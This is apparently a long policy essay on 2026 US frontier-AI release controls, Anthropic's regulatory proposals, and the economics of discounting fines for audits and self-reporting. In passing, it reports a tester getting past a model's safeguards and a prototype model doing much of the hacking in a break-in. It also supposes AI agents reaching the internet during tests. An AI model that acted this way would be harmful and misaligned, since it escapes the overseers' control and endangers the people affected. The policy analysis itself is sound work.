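President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made government access to AI models before release voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. If those partners get the model weeks before the public does, the whole process can take much longer than 30 days.

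The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. Lawfare reports that the White House canceled the signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, after calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One worry about the draft was that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

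Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation, and Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

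Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

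The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This fits an employee who handles a model's weights, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet gets answers without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of technology. The letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, even though it also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

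Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. A company challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

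### Is this a licensing system?

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner cites these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. He says no single step created a licensing system, but the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves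 private companies' releases.

Conner is right about the practical effect, because OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a request from a government that had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. But Conner's argument rests mainly on two cases a few weeks apart, and under a real licensing system, developers would at least know what they have to do to get a license. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release.

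Congress has not authorized a mandatory permit system. Just Security argues that such a system would need a basis in existing or new law, and that courts would quickly block one without it. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to contest in court.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had earlier warned that, under secret rules, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

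Tech Policy Press points out that the government could keep the tests classified and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it does for chips under export controls. Clear rules would also help American companies sell abroad, because few foreign businesses want to depend on a model that Washington can switch off overnight.

### Amodei's aviation model

Days before Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have formal power to stop dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that publishing safety information was enough while the risks were uncertain, but that AI now needs binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate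 the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, subject to safeguards against political favoritism.

Amodei compares this to aviation regulation, but an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. In the more detailed Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, a developer does not need approval. It must engage an outside evaluator "regularly", which need not mean before every release. The agency could then act if:

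- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It would not license models, but it could stop a developer whose evaluation was inadequate without having to prove that its model was dangerous.

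### The bill Anthropic circulated

The framework offered policymakers several ways to limit the agency's power, including making it go to court. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft made a court order compulsory. The table draws on Anthropic's framework and two accounts of the bill, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

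| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what grounds? | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Who can evaluate? | Qualified evaluators, possibly with licenses or ratings | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
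| What happens to state law? | Congress overrides it only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state frontier laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim argues that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode objects that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The bill would also prevent Commerce from setting standards for evaluators or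 for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does approve of its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Calvin's objection is the weaker one, since Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk to get an order at all, and a judge could hardly ignore that risk. The word "imminent" looks like a bigger problem. An unreleased model may be very dangerous even if no particular attack is close, so Commerce might be unable to meet the test until after its release.

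Requiring a court order is not unreasonable in itself, especially after what happened to Anthropic in June. American courts have long distrusted rules that require official permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to either approve a film promptly or go to court and prove it could be banned. Nobody knows whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for them should include such protections anyway. Anthropic's framework also allowed temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them.

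Anthropic first defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 7 December, replying to Bullock, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, and admitted not having read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

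In the same reply, Amodei said that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its wording on state laws was too broad (凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026)). Amodei promised to support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and the power to hold back releases on safety grounds, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum. These commitments are much closer to the June framework than to the bill, and they are hard to reconcile with the company's first statement. The best evidence of Anthropic's position will be which bills it supports in the new Congress.

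### When blocking a release is worth the cost

Release controls make the most sense for harm that nobody can undo. Commerce could shut down Fable 5 because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. The letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights, because developers then lose control of a model, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. For a model on the developer's own servers, a power to suspend access quickly could achieve much of what a release control would.

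Current tests are weak, which is a good reason not to rely on a license. Suppose that five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches three of the five but also fails ten of the 95 safe ones. The agency would block 13 models, ten of them safe, and approve two dangerous ones. The June order's tests measure only cyber capabilities, so they could miss a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens.

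Better tests will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's own plan for regulation, published in June, had far more on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or who would assess the models. Until the tests improve, mandatory testing with a power to block release is better than a license, because the agency can act on a clear danger without certifying that every other model is safe.

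A control on releases can also protect established companies. Sacks has mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses (Fortune (2026)). A large developer can withstand the delay. A review that costs $20 million would take 4% of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.1% of one earning $20 billion. Anthropic's framework limits this problem by exempting developers with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. The exemption would not help customers whom the government leaves off the list of trusted partners. A bank with early access to a model could use it to repair its software weeks before its competitors could.

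The James Madison Institute warns that a power over releases will inevitably become a political tool. Rozenshtein gives some reason to worry, reporting that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. But the government took that action without any licensing law. Refusing to pass one would leave its improvised powers in place, while a statute could require published reasons, equal treatment and a quick hearing.

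### Models that stay inside the company

A control that begins at release doesn't cover a model the developer never sells. The prototype that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in was such a model, so a licensing agency might never have seen it. A strict license could make this problem worse, because a developer waiting for permission can keep using the model for its own research, with fewer people watching.

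Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, but it is unclear under the framework whether the agency could stop a company from using them. In December, Amodei also proposed a waiting period to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors. This would control internal use directly, but a regulator would need access to the company's records to check that the developer was waiting.

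Legislators could instead require the tests before developers give a new model access to their internal systems or let it do substantial research. Developers would then have to test the model while it was still contained, even if they had no plans to release it.

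## Why a regulator would reward effort

A law can make developers test a model before they use it, but it can hardly specify how hard they must look for problems. Looking hard is expensive, and the findings may later become evidence against the developer. A regulator can encourage developers to look anyway by fining careful companies less for the same violation. Economists and legal scholars have worked out when this helps and when it makes companies behave worse.

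### The basic model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in 1968. If *p* is the chance that the regulator detects a violation and *F* is the fine, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. A company takes a precaution if its cost, *c*, is less than the resulting drop in the company's expected penalty.

Suppose a smaller model developer faces the AI Act's maximum fine of €15 million, and the regulator detects one violation in ten. The expected penalty is then €1.5 million. A developer that would otherwise commit the violation will spend up to €1.5 million on a safeguard that reliably prevents it, and up to €750,000 on one that works half the time.

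Whether this is enough depends on the harm. If the violation does €1.5 million of damage to other people, the developer's incentive is about right. If it does €6 million of damage, the fine would have to be €60 million. In general, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. The regulator could also hire more inspectors to raise that chance, but a larger fine is cheaper, as long as the company can pay it.

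### Why a company might prefer not to look

An internal audit may prevent some violations, but it also makes the regulator more likely to learn about the rest. The company may report what it finds, an employee may tell the authorities, or the regulator may demand the files. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) mentions the securities firm Princeton Newport, where the US government drew evidence from the firm's documents and recordings of traders' phone calls. A developer's logs of what its AI agents did could be just as useful to the AI Office.

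Suppose an audit raises the chance of a penalty for a violation from 0.1 to 0.4. With a fine of €15 million, the expected penalty rises from €1.5 million to €6 million, so the company is €4.5 million better off not auditing. To remove this disadvantage, the regulator would have to cut the fine by 75%, to €3.75 million, for companies that audit themselves and report what they find.

| What the company does | Chance of a penalty | Fine | Expected penalty |
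|---|---|---|---|
| Does not audit | 0.1 | €15 million | €1.5 million |
| Audits, with no discount | 0.4 | €15 million | €6 million |
| Audits and reports, with a 75% discount | 0.4 | €3.75 million | €1.5 million |
| Pretends to audit and gets the discount | 0.1 | €3.75 million | €375,000 |

Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Raising the fine for everyone does not solve it. With a €30 million fine, the expected penalty would be €3 million without an audit and €12 million with one, so an audit would raise the company's expected penalty by €9 million instead of €4.5 million.

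The example leaves out the cost of the audit. If that is €200,000, the reduced fine has to be €3.25 million or less.

It also leaves out the violations that the audit prevents. With those included, a smaller discount is enough. Employees are more careful when they expect somebody to check, and the company can repair a fault before it causes another violation. If the audit prevents half of all violations, the company breaks even with a fine of €7.5 million, a discount of 50%. If it prevents more than three-quarters of them, the company gains even without a discount, not counting the audit's cost.

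Monitoring prevents some wrongs, but often too few to offset the higher chance that the company is caught for the rest. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring reduces the number of wrongs from five to three but raises the chance of detecting each one from one-fifth to one-half. The company can therefore expect to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, whatever the size of the fine.

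### From finding a violation to reporting it

Even a 75% discount may not make a company report a violation it finds. Before the audit, the company expects to pay €1.5 million whether or not it looks for violations. Once it has found one, reporting it reduces the fine from €15 million to €3.75 million, but the company is certain to pay. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering the violation on its own, the expected cost of keeping quiet is only €3 million.

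Arlen and Kraakman therefore propose a high standard fine and a lower one for companies that monitor themselves, investigate and report. In this example, a fine of more than €18.75 million for hiding a known violation would make reporting cheaper. The regulator could instead cut the fine for reported violations below €3 million, but companies would then have less reason to prevent violations.

Under the proposal, even a company that did everything right would pay a reduced fine for a violation. A regulator can check whether a company carried out an audit, but it is much harder to judge whether managers' bonuses encourage staff to rush a release. A company that still has to pay for violations has a reason to fix such bonuses itself. The remaining fine also makes the price of a product reflect the harm it does. Without the fine, the company would sell too much of a harmful product.

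Lower fines for companies that actually monitor their staff can also make those companies' warnings to staff believable. A brokerage that says it reviews recorded phone calls can save money by not reviewing them, as long as its brokers believe the warning. But the brokers may realize this and ignore the warning. If the brokerage must prove it reviews calls to qualify for a lower fine, it has a good reason to review them.

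These arguments mostly concern employees whom the company cannot fully control. Arlen (2012) concludes in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that the state generally needs to punish both the individuals and the company. For most important corporate crimes, the best structure of company penalties also differs from the one in Becker's model of individual crime.

### Kaplow and Shavell on self-reporting

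In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose that violators, who already know what they have done, be allowed to confess and pay the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. If the fine is €15 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, a company that reports its violation would pay just under €1.5 million.

This has almost no effect on deterrence. Under either system, a company that stands to gain €2 million from a violation will commit it, and one that stands to gain €1 million will not. But the regulator no longer has to inspect the companies that confess.

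Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies commit a violation, and the regulator inspects a random tenth of all companies at €50,000 per inspection. Its 100 inspections cost €5 million. If the 200 violators report themselves, it needs to inspect only a tenth of the other 800, which costs €4 million. It can't stop inspecting altogether, because violators report themselves only if they might otherwise be caught.

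The discount here is 90%, compared with 75% in the audit example, because these companies already know about their violations. A company that has not yet looked for violations has only a 40% chance of having to pay. The expected penalty is about €1.5 million in both cases.

Self-reporting has other advantages. A small developer may strongly prefer paying €1.5 million for certain to a one-in-ten chance of a fine that would ruin it. An early report can also help limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. The savings are even larger if inspectors sometimes miss violations, because the regulator would otherwise need more inspections to deter the same companies.

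The main disadvantage of self-reporting is having to process the reports. Without it, the regulator in the example would have penalized 20 of the 200 violators, so it has 180 additional cases. If each costs more than about €5,600 to handle, the €1 million saving disappears. Self-reporting therefore suits serious violations better than trivial ones, unless the reports are very simple.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to make confession worthwhile. They also pointed out that some companies do not know they have broken a rule, so no discount will lead them to report it. This is a serious limitation in AI, because even the developer may not know what its model can do.

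### When the regulator cannot recognize effort

Credit for effort can easily go to the wrong companies. In the last row of the table, a company that gets the discount for a sham audit, which finds nothing, faces an expected penalty of only €375,000. It does better than both the company that audits honestly and the one that openly does nothing, and this financial incentive is behind much cosmetic compliance.

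Checking the audit after a violation is discovered may not be enough to deter sham audits. Suppose the regulator recognizes 80% of sham audits and fines those companies the full €15 million. A company with a sham audit then has an expected penalty of about €1.3 million, still less than the €1.5 million an honest company can expect to pay on top of its audit costs. If the regulator doubles the fine for a sham audit to €30 million, the expected penalty rises to almost €2.5 million.

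The opposite mistake is also expensive. If the regulator wrongly refuses the discount to 30% of companies with genuine audits, an honest company's expected penalty rises to €2.85 million, nearly twice what it would be if the company had never looked for problems. A cautious company may therefore decide the discount is not worth pursuing. Publishing the criteria in advance would help honest companies, but dishonest ones would also learn what to imitate.

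### Discounts that increase harm

A discount can also backfire if the company really does make violations easier to detect. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that profits from misconduct even after paying the fine. The regulator eventually catches the company and fines it a share of all its profit from the misconduct up to that point.

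In their main example, the fine takes two-thirds of that profit, and the regulator has a 40% chance of detecting the misconduct in each period. A voluntary compliance program raises that chance to 60% and cuts the company's fine by 40%. The misconduct then lasts a third less time on average, but because it is more profitable, the company does nearly three times as much of the harmful activity in each period. The table shows the total expected harm, in the model's own units, for three levels of the fine.

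| Share of the profit that the full fine takes | No program | Voluntary program, 40% discount | Same program, compulsory, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| One-sixth | 15.6 | 15.6, because the company declines the offer | 11.2 |

The discount helps only in the middle row, and even there a compulsory program works better, and doubling the fine would work better still. The results for self-reporting are similar. With the highest fine, a 50% discount raises expected harm from 7.9 to 9.2, and a 90% discount raises it to 11.6.

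In the paper's model, the result is even less favorable for misconduct that can happen only once. Detecting such misconduct sooner cannot shorten it, so a discount never reduces the harm and may increase it. This would apply to a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous AI model and causes a single disaster. It would not apply to an audit that finds the danger before release and leads the developer to fix it, because the paper's model leaves out programs that prevent harm this way.

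Kaplow and Shavell argued that self-reporting can save enforcement costs. Admati and colleagues agree, but object that the extra harm may outweigh the savings. The size of the discount explains much of the disagreement. Kaplow and Shavell set the payment for reporting close to the expected penalty for silence. In Admati and colleagues' newer model, a company that stays silent always eventually pays the full fine, so a discount of 50% or 90% makes misconduct much cheaper.

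The models also assume different kinds of misconduct. In Admati and colleagues' model, a company's leaders choose the profitable amount of harm and can adjust managers' pay to get it. Arlen and Kraakman are more concerned with employees who break rules, sometimes against the company's interests. An engineer who skips a safety test to save time fits Arlen and Kraakman's older model. If the chief executive orders the engineer to skip the test so that the product can launch before a competitor's, Admati and colleagues' model fits better, and a discount is much harder to defend.

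### Licenses that only compliant developers would buy

A regulator could reward results instead of effort. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test an AI system from outside but cannot see its training data or inner workings. A limited number of tests can also give a misleading result.

In their scheme, the developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license from a menu. Each license sets how much the developer can charge for its service, depending on the test results. The regulator designs the menu so that only developers of compliant systems expect to earn more than the fee, and the others stay away. The researchers call this a "perfect market outcome".

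For example, suppose the fee is €1 million, and a developer whose system passes a strict test gets a license that lets it earn €20 million. A developer whose bad system has a 4% chance of passing by luck expects to earn €800,000, which is less than the fee, so it does not enter. A developer whose good system has a 50% chance of passing expects to earn €10 million, so it enters. The regulator does not need to know in advance which systems are good, because each developer has a financial reason to act on what it knows about its own.

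Their main result is that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. As a technical condition, the set of non-compliant systems must also include its own boundary. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for men and for women. One system scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random gets 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either system.

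The regulator could refuse to license anything that looks like such a mixture, but it would then also reject a single system that scores 82.5% for both groups. It could use average accuracy instead, so that developers gain nothing by mixing systems. But the system that scores only 70% for women would then pass on its own, with an average of 82.5%. Checklists usually have this problem, because a system can fail them in several ways. Some regulators might accept the mixture, since the service reaches the required accuracy for both groups. Regulators that object to it need to see which systems the developer is using.

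Three small experiments tested the idea. In the first, a simulated developer mixed three prohibited patterns of results. The developer got a profitable license from a regulator that checked each pattern separately, but not from one that also prohibited mixtures.

The second used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model learned to rely partly on the background. The researchers trained another model to do better on unusual cases, such as waterbirds on land. With a fee of 15 and a maximum license value of 250, that model's license reached the maximum, while the ordinary model never earned back its fee.

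The third experiment simulated a rule limiting the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. The license kept out developers that broke the rule, but it used a stricter measure than the rule did, so some developers that narrowly complied could also have stayed out.

These experiments show that the mathematics can work in simple cases, but they don't show that a government could run such a market. The theory assumes that developers know whether their systems comply and care only about expected profit from the license. An overconfident developer might enter the market with a system that doesn't comply, and a developer whose investors reward it for launching might pay the fee even if it expected a loss. The tests would also have to detect a system's faults. Testing a sample of ordinary requests can measure unequal accuracy, but it will probably miss a dangerous ability that appears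 only once in many millions of uses.

### Designing credit that works

If a regulator can specify a precaution and check that companies take it, the regulator should normally require it. Admati and colleagues give the example of American power plants, which must report important pollutants every hour and face a penalty if they do not. Credit is more useful for work that a rule cannot describe well, such as searching for an unexpected danger in a new model.

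The full fine has to be high enough before the regulator offers a discount. If legislators want careful companies to pay €3.75 million and careless ones €15 million, the incentives are the same whether they call the difference a discount or a surcharge. But if the existing fine is only €3.75 million and they take 75% off, misconduct becomes cheaper. One safeguard is to take away all the profit from a violation and discount only the rest of the fine.

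Credit should depend on conduct that the regulator has verified. For AI developers, the regulator could pick a few audits at random, repeat some of the tests and check what the developer did about the results. These checks should happen before anything goes wrong as well as afterward, because a sham audit may otherwise go unexamined for years. The penalty for faking an audit or hiding its results should be higher than the ordinary fine.

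By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the discount for reporting should shrink as detection becomes more likely. A company that reports when the chance of detection is 0.1 might pay €1.5 million. If it waits until the regulator has sent an information request and the chance is 0.6, it should pay about €9 million. Admati and colleagues describe a different approach by federal prosecutors in Manhattan, where a company that reports its own fraud can avoid prosecution and fines even if whistleblowers or the press have already exposed it, provided it makes reasonable efforts to compensate the victims.

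Suppose a law had required OpenAI to stop its agents from reaching the internet during tests. The company would have earned the largest discount by reporting the alert on 27 June, when outsiders knew nothing about it. By the time of its public announcement on 21 July, law enforcement already knew about the break-in, so the company should have received a much smaller discount for the same information.

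## Legal rewards for good-faith risk management

The AI laws passed so far mostly reward companies through older legal devices, such as defenses, presumptions and grace periods, each with different requirements. None sets discounts by formula. A reward's value also depends on the size of the penalty. Avoiding a $12,000 penalty entirely saves a company much less than a 20% discount on a €15 million fine.

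| Reward | What the company must show | Who has to prove it | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas defense | It discovered the violation in one of four ways | Probably the company | No liability under the act |
| EU presumption of conformity | Its system or model meets a published standard | The company shows that it met the standard; the authority must then disprove compliance | The law treats it as complying |
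| Signing the EU's Code of Practice | It follows the Code | The company | Simpler supervision and perhaps a smaller fine |
| Texas cure period | It fixed the violation within 60 days | The company, in a written statement | No lawsuit |
| EU fine factors | Precautions, cooperation, self-reporting | In practice the company, though the authority decides | Possibly a smaller fine |
| EU sandbox | It followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance | In practice the company | No fine under the AI Act |

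### The Texas defenses

Section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* contains two defenses. A company is not liable if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. It is also not liable if it discovers a violation through:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including attacks by its own testers
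- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk management framework

Under the Texas law, following NIST's framework helps a company only if its internal review found the violation. This is narrower than Fryc's description of a defense for companies that comply with the framework. A company that followed the framework but first learned of the violation from the attorney general gets no protection for having done so. If a test revealed the problem, a company is protected even if it has never used the framework.

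The text is too generous in another respect, because it doesn't require the company to fix what it found, tell anyone or act by any deadline. Under a literal reading, a company could discover a violation in a test, leave the system running and escape liability. A court might reject that reading, since the act requires courts to apply it broadly to promote its purposes, which include protecting people from known risks. The act also doesn't specify who has to prove how the company discovered the violation. Courts normally put that burden on the defendant.

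Texas also has a rebuttable presumption that everyone used reasonable care, and a company doesn't have to do anything to earn it. It is hard to see what this adds, because nothing else in the same chapter requires reasonable care. Most of the chapter's prohibitions depend on intent. For example, it bans developing or using AI systems "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and worse results for one group do not by themselves prove that intent.

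DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) lists the intent standard alongside the safe harbors as features meant to favor innovation. The intent standard matters much more, because a company that tried to comply and made a mistake has usually not violated the act and so doesn't need a safe harbor. The safe harbors would mainly help a large company that discovers, for example, that one of its managers deliberately set up a tool to reject older applicants.

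### Presumptions of conformity in the EU

If a company's high-risk AI system or general-purpose model meets a harmonized standard, EU law presumes that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption is set out in Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A European standards body writes the standard at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. An authority that disputes compliance has to show why. It can still act against a compliant system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

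Applying the relevant standards in full also saves some companies money. It lets a vendor of biometric software assess its own system, which an outside body would otherwise have to do. Vendors of hiring and credit tools assess their own systems either way, so they gain only more legal certainty.

If the standards arrive late or are inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications that carry the same presumption. A provider that uses its own method instead must do the extra work of justifying that it is at least equivalent.

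The law also presumes, more narrowly, that a high-risk system meets one of the Act's data requirements if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting where people will use it. The vendor that trained its credit model on people with regular salaries could hardly rely on this presumption when selling to a bank in a farming region.

Presumptions like these suit requirements that a standard can describe precisely. They are riskier where the standard mostly prescribes a process, because a company could follow every step and still sell a biased tool, and the authority would have to prove the bias. But without standards, an honest vendor has to guess what an official will later consider adequate, and a wrong guess hurts small vendors most.

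### What signing the Code of Practice brings

Model developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance, though signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

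A developer that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter, and any signatory can withdraw at any time. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), following the Code may also count in a developer's favor when the Commission sets a fine. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce where signatories can discuss how to apply the Code.

The Office can reasonably ask more questions of a developer that has explained less. But it risks going easy on signatories just because they signed, which takes almost no effort. It could avoid this by checking a few of each signatory's commitments every year and treating any developer that has not kept them as if it had never signed.

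The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith and help them comply. In one set of answers, the European Commission said the Office would "not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments. In another, the Commission went further and said the Office would not reproach these companies for violating the AI Act either.

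The Commission gave up little by making this promise, because it couldn't fine any model developer until 2 August 2026. The promise probably encouraged companies to sign before they had finished the work, and some of the Code's security measures take a long time to put in place. The Commission also announced from the start when the leniency would end, so any signatory that faces a fine now had fair warning.

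### Time to fix a violation

Before suing a company, the Texas attorney general must notify it in writing and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if, in that time, the company fixes the violation and states in writing that it has done so, documented how, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

The act's cure period has no exception for deliberate or repeated violations. Since most of the act's prohibitions require intent, the cure period will mostly benefit companies that broke the law on purpose, which is a strange result for a rule meant to encourage good faith.

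A company that doesn't fix a violation pays $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it doesn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so 30 days could cost up to $1.2 million. But a company that breaks the promises in its written statement to the attorney general faces only the lowest range, $10,000 to $12,000. The penalty for a false statement should be higher than the penalty for the violation it conceals.

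Colorado's new act has a better cure rule. Under the text from the Colorado General Assembly, the attorney general offers a company 60 days to cure a violation only if a cure seems possible, and doesn't have to offer them if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies missed the deadline. The rule expires in 2030, and these reports will give legislators some evidence for deciding whether to renew it.

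Suppose an employer saves $50,000 a year by not sending the required notices to 1,000 applicants. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so the total could reach $20 million if a court counted each applicant separately. Even a 1% chance of that maximum is an expected penalty of $200,000, well above the savings. But with a guaranteed cure period, the employer can wait until the attorney general's letter arrives before sending notices. The exception for knowing violations removes this advantage only if the attorney general can show what the employer knew.

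The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee for this work.

Cure periods make the most sense for missing paperwork, which a company can supply late without much harm, and less sense when the damage has already happened. An employer can repair a biased hiring tool in 60 days, but the repair will not give jobs to the applicants the tool already wrongly rejected.

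### What makes a fine smaller

When a national authority in the EU sets a fine, Article 99 of the AI Act requires it to consider, among other things:

- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently
- what technical and organizational precautions it had taken
- how far it cooperated with the authority
- what it did to reduce the harm
- how the authority learned of the violation, and in particular whether the company reported it

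These factors are sensible and cover much of what a supervisor would want to reward, but the article doesn't weight them or set a minimum discount. A company deciding whether to report itself therefore can't work out what it would gain, and its lawyers will probably assume it would get no discount.

The rules are different for model developers, whom the Commission can fine under Article 101 only for intentional or negligent violations. It must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code or during an investigation. The article does not mention self-reporting. The Commission could still reward it, since fines must be proportionate, but a laboratory that reports a dangerous test has a weaker claim to leniency than an employer that reports a biased hiring tool. This seems backward, because the AI Office depends on laboratories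 to report things that outsiders cannot see.

The 2026 amendments give companies another way to settle a case. The AI Office can now accept binding commitments from providers of the AI systems it supervises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A provider that finds a fault in its chatbot can therefore offer a plan to fix it, much as a model developer can.

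Other countries use similar lists. Under the bill that Brazil's Senate passed, penalties would depend partly on a violator's good faith, cooperation, prompt corrections and internal procedures for reducing risk. Britain's data protection regulator says in a policy quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that it will take account of self-reporting and strong internal accountability. Neither the bill nor the policy specifies how much these factors would change a penalty.

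### When is a mistake honest?

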